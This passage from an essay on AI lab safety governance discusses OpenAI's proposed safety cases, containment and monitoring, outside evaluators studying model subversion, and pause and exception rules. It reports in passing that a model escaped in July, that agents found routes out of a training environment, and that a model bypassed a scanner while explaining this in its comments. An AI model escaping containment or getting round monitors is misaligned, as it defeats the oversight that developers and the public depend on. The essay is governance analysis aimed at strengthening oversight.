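| What would defeat it | A working route out, a missed alert, a stop that takes more than an hour, or signs that the attacking models held back |
| Who approves | Named leaders, each of whom can refuse |

OpenAI wants evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff would fix training environments that reward cheating and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run must stop. For containment, they would use partly trained versions of the model to attack every service it could reach, and keep transcripts that nobody can alter. Monitoring would have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

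According to a Chinese news account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a staff member from another team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The search for flaws continues after approval. If a new security flaw undermines the case, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once. In September, the faulty resolver would have invalidated the containment claim for every run that relied on that resolver.

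A research head or vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist review the finished case, and any of the three can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI plans to count this in performance reviews.

In his newsletter, thezvi called the proposal a good aspirational list but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff, since the three approvers all come from one level of management. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. He is right about attempts, because a failed escape attempt reveals as much about a model's alignment as a successful one.

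In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails, which would put the decision to restart work outside OpenAI's control.

Older industries have also learned that a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A dissent written by another team is a sensible defence against that kind of assumption, provided its author's career doesn't depend on the run going ahead.

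In November OpenAI described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gains access to real tools and users, its alignment and the controls around it matter more.

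The November account is less clear about who decides. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee, and doesn't mention the three vetoes. The two documents therefore give different answers about who can lift a hold. The reviews between stages are also scheduled, so they wouldn't catch a flaw that appears in the middle of training, and someone would have to notice that the safety case is no longer valid.

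### What outsiders can check

Outsiders learned of the October restart only on October 23, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. They could read what the company had fixed, but they had no restart condition set before the stop to compare the fixes with.

Outside assessors' access has since improved. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and the research companies Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The six will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

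Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, Apollo's four questions are close to the claims in a safety case, so its reports should give outsiders something specific to check. But the reports won't show whether a future restart was justified unless an assessor sees the evidence at the time. OpenAI could make restarts easier to judge with almost no effort if it published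 the condition for resuming work when it announces a stop, and later the date when work resumes.

### Turning an event into a new test

An incident also shows what the scheduled evaluations missed, and OpenAI based its new tests for the long-task model on such failures. In one, the model bypassed a scanner and explained in its comments that it was doing so. OpenAI's monitoring now follows the direction of a whole session instead of judging each action separately, IT Brief New Zealand reports.

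Tests made from past incidents become less reliable if the developer also trains on them, because a model can learn, for example, to leave one scanner alone without getting better at respecting limits in general. Staff should write several test versions of each incident, with different tools and incentives to break the rules, and keep some out of training.

The incident should also change what triggers an evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, "if applicable". This lets an incident inform an assessment without requiring a new one. A firmer rule would set a deadline after each serious incident for staff to retest the ability it revealed.

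Sometimes the developer should also lower the alarm level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had not monitored the model that escaped in July because it underestimated what the model could do. If an incident shows that a model is twice as capable as last forecast, the developer should widen its safety buffer until its forecasts improve. In the earlier example of a model that becomes dangerous at 40-hour tasks, doubling a 3.4x buffer would lower the alarm level from about 12 hours to about six.

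### The Preparedness Framework rewrite

Changes like these belong in the framework, and on August 18 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the current version dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. OpenAI wants the new version to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but it gave no date for it.

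By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published any new framework text. It had announced important rules in blog posts instead, and when it released GPT-6.2 in November, it still classified the model using the existing High and Critical levels.

One argument for waiting is that OpenAI has changed its rules on monitoring, isolation and internet access since August, so a framework finished in September would already be out of date. But Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frameworks that companies release early and keep correcting, because mature risk management could take decades to develop. He suggests that critics focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions left open.

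By that standard, OpenAI has been quick to revise its practices but slow to revise its framework. The difference matters because California requires large developers to justify any material change to their published frameworks within 30 days. The September guidelines probably don't count as part of the framework, since OpenAI calls them initial and expects them to evolve. If so, the company could drop the dissent or the vetoes next year without giving a reason, and outsiders might never find out.

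### Loosening the rules because of rivals

Incidents usually push a developer towards stricter rules, and competition pushes it towards looser ones. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

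The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Critics worry that the least careful company would then set the standard for everyone. Once one company had lowered its safeguards, a second could lower its own to just above that level, and a third could cite both as justification. OpenAI also introduced the clause at a bad time, when the press was reporting that the company had shortened its safety tests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* recounts.

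The clause is more reasonable for misuse than for control incidents. People planning misuse can choose the least protected model available, so a second, slightly better protected model may add little risk. But the risks of control incidents add up across companies, because one company's escaped agents don't make another's any less likely to escape. Suppose a careless rival's agents have a 5% chance of causing a disaster this year, and OpenAI's, after an adjustment, have a 3% chance. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but if the two risks are independent, the chance of a disaster would be almost 8%, compared with 5% from the rival alone. OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause, which would be safer if it covered only misuse.

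In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause training if it lacked adequate protections. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. According to the policy, if careful developers pause, the least careful set the pace and those that paused lose their chance to do useful safety research.

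Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried in the same article that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A pledge that applies only when the company is ahead also stops applying once competitors catch up, when the company is most tempted to cut corners.

Events since then support parts of both arguments. Anthropic paused some training in the summer and delayed its next model in the autumn, though no pledge required it to do either. It told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any security incident. In late September, however, thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear lead at the top of the market, so the delay may not show what the company would do if it fell behind.

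OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules that bind all AI laboratories. In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. It had to decide on the pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would let authorities block dangerous releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan to set up a standards body in early 2027.

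A shared rule needs a measure that every company can trust. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. It has published how its own models' scores changed over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

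### How exceptions become the rule

Rules can also weaken without anyone revising them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a rocket booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

NASA's engineers first found a damaged O-ring in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, so they investigated, and calculated that a ring would still seal with more damage than they had seen. The shuttle kept flying and more rings came back damaged, but because each flight had ended safely, engineers began to treat the damage as normal. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

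Vaughan's main finding is that managers mostly followed the rules. Each decision looked reasonable next to the one before it, and nobody went back to compare the latest flight with the original design. She had hindsight, and most exceptions in most organisations do no harm. But in 2003, investigators found much the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*.

A few safe exceptions are weak evidence that the next one is safe. If each has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, ten in a row will pass without any 82% of the time, and staff will naturally conclude that the rule was too strict. Over 50 exceptions, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 64%.

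The connections OpenAI kept for logging and authentication show how this could happen in an AI laboratory. Each probably looked like a harmless exception to the environment's isolation, until the company's own agents found ways out through nearly all of them. Critics also see a larger shift. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Sean Heelan complains that OpenAI assumes training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems.

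### Limits on emergency rules

Governments have a similar problem with emergency powers, which tend to outlast the emergency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants states to limit these powers before an AI crisis tempts a governor to abuse them. It recommends that governors act only on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. An emergency declaration would lapse within a short time, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers applied to AI.

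Its examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless legislators extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers. The institute argues that the limits it proposes wouldn't slow anyone down in the first hours of a crisis, because they apply later.

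Developers could apply these limits to exceptions that loosen a safety rule. For example, if a research team needed live internet access to finish an experiment, the exception would specify the run, the websites and the reason, and would end after five days. For the rival-release clause, an outside body could confirm that the rival's model was dangerous, and the adjusted requirements could lapse after 90 days.

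Restrictions, by contrast, should each have a date by which someone must review them, and stay in force until that person decides. If a ban on internet access expired automatically, a dangerous system could regain access because nobody had checked the calendar. The review date also guards against a temporary ban becoming permanent through neglect.

NASA's waivers before the *Challenger* accident each covered only one flight, but someone signed a new one before each launch, so expiry dates would not have prevented the accident. Renewing an exception should require new evidence and approval from someone who doesn't want the exception. After a second renewal, the developer should have to either end the practice or publicly change the rule.
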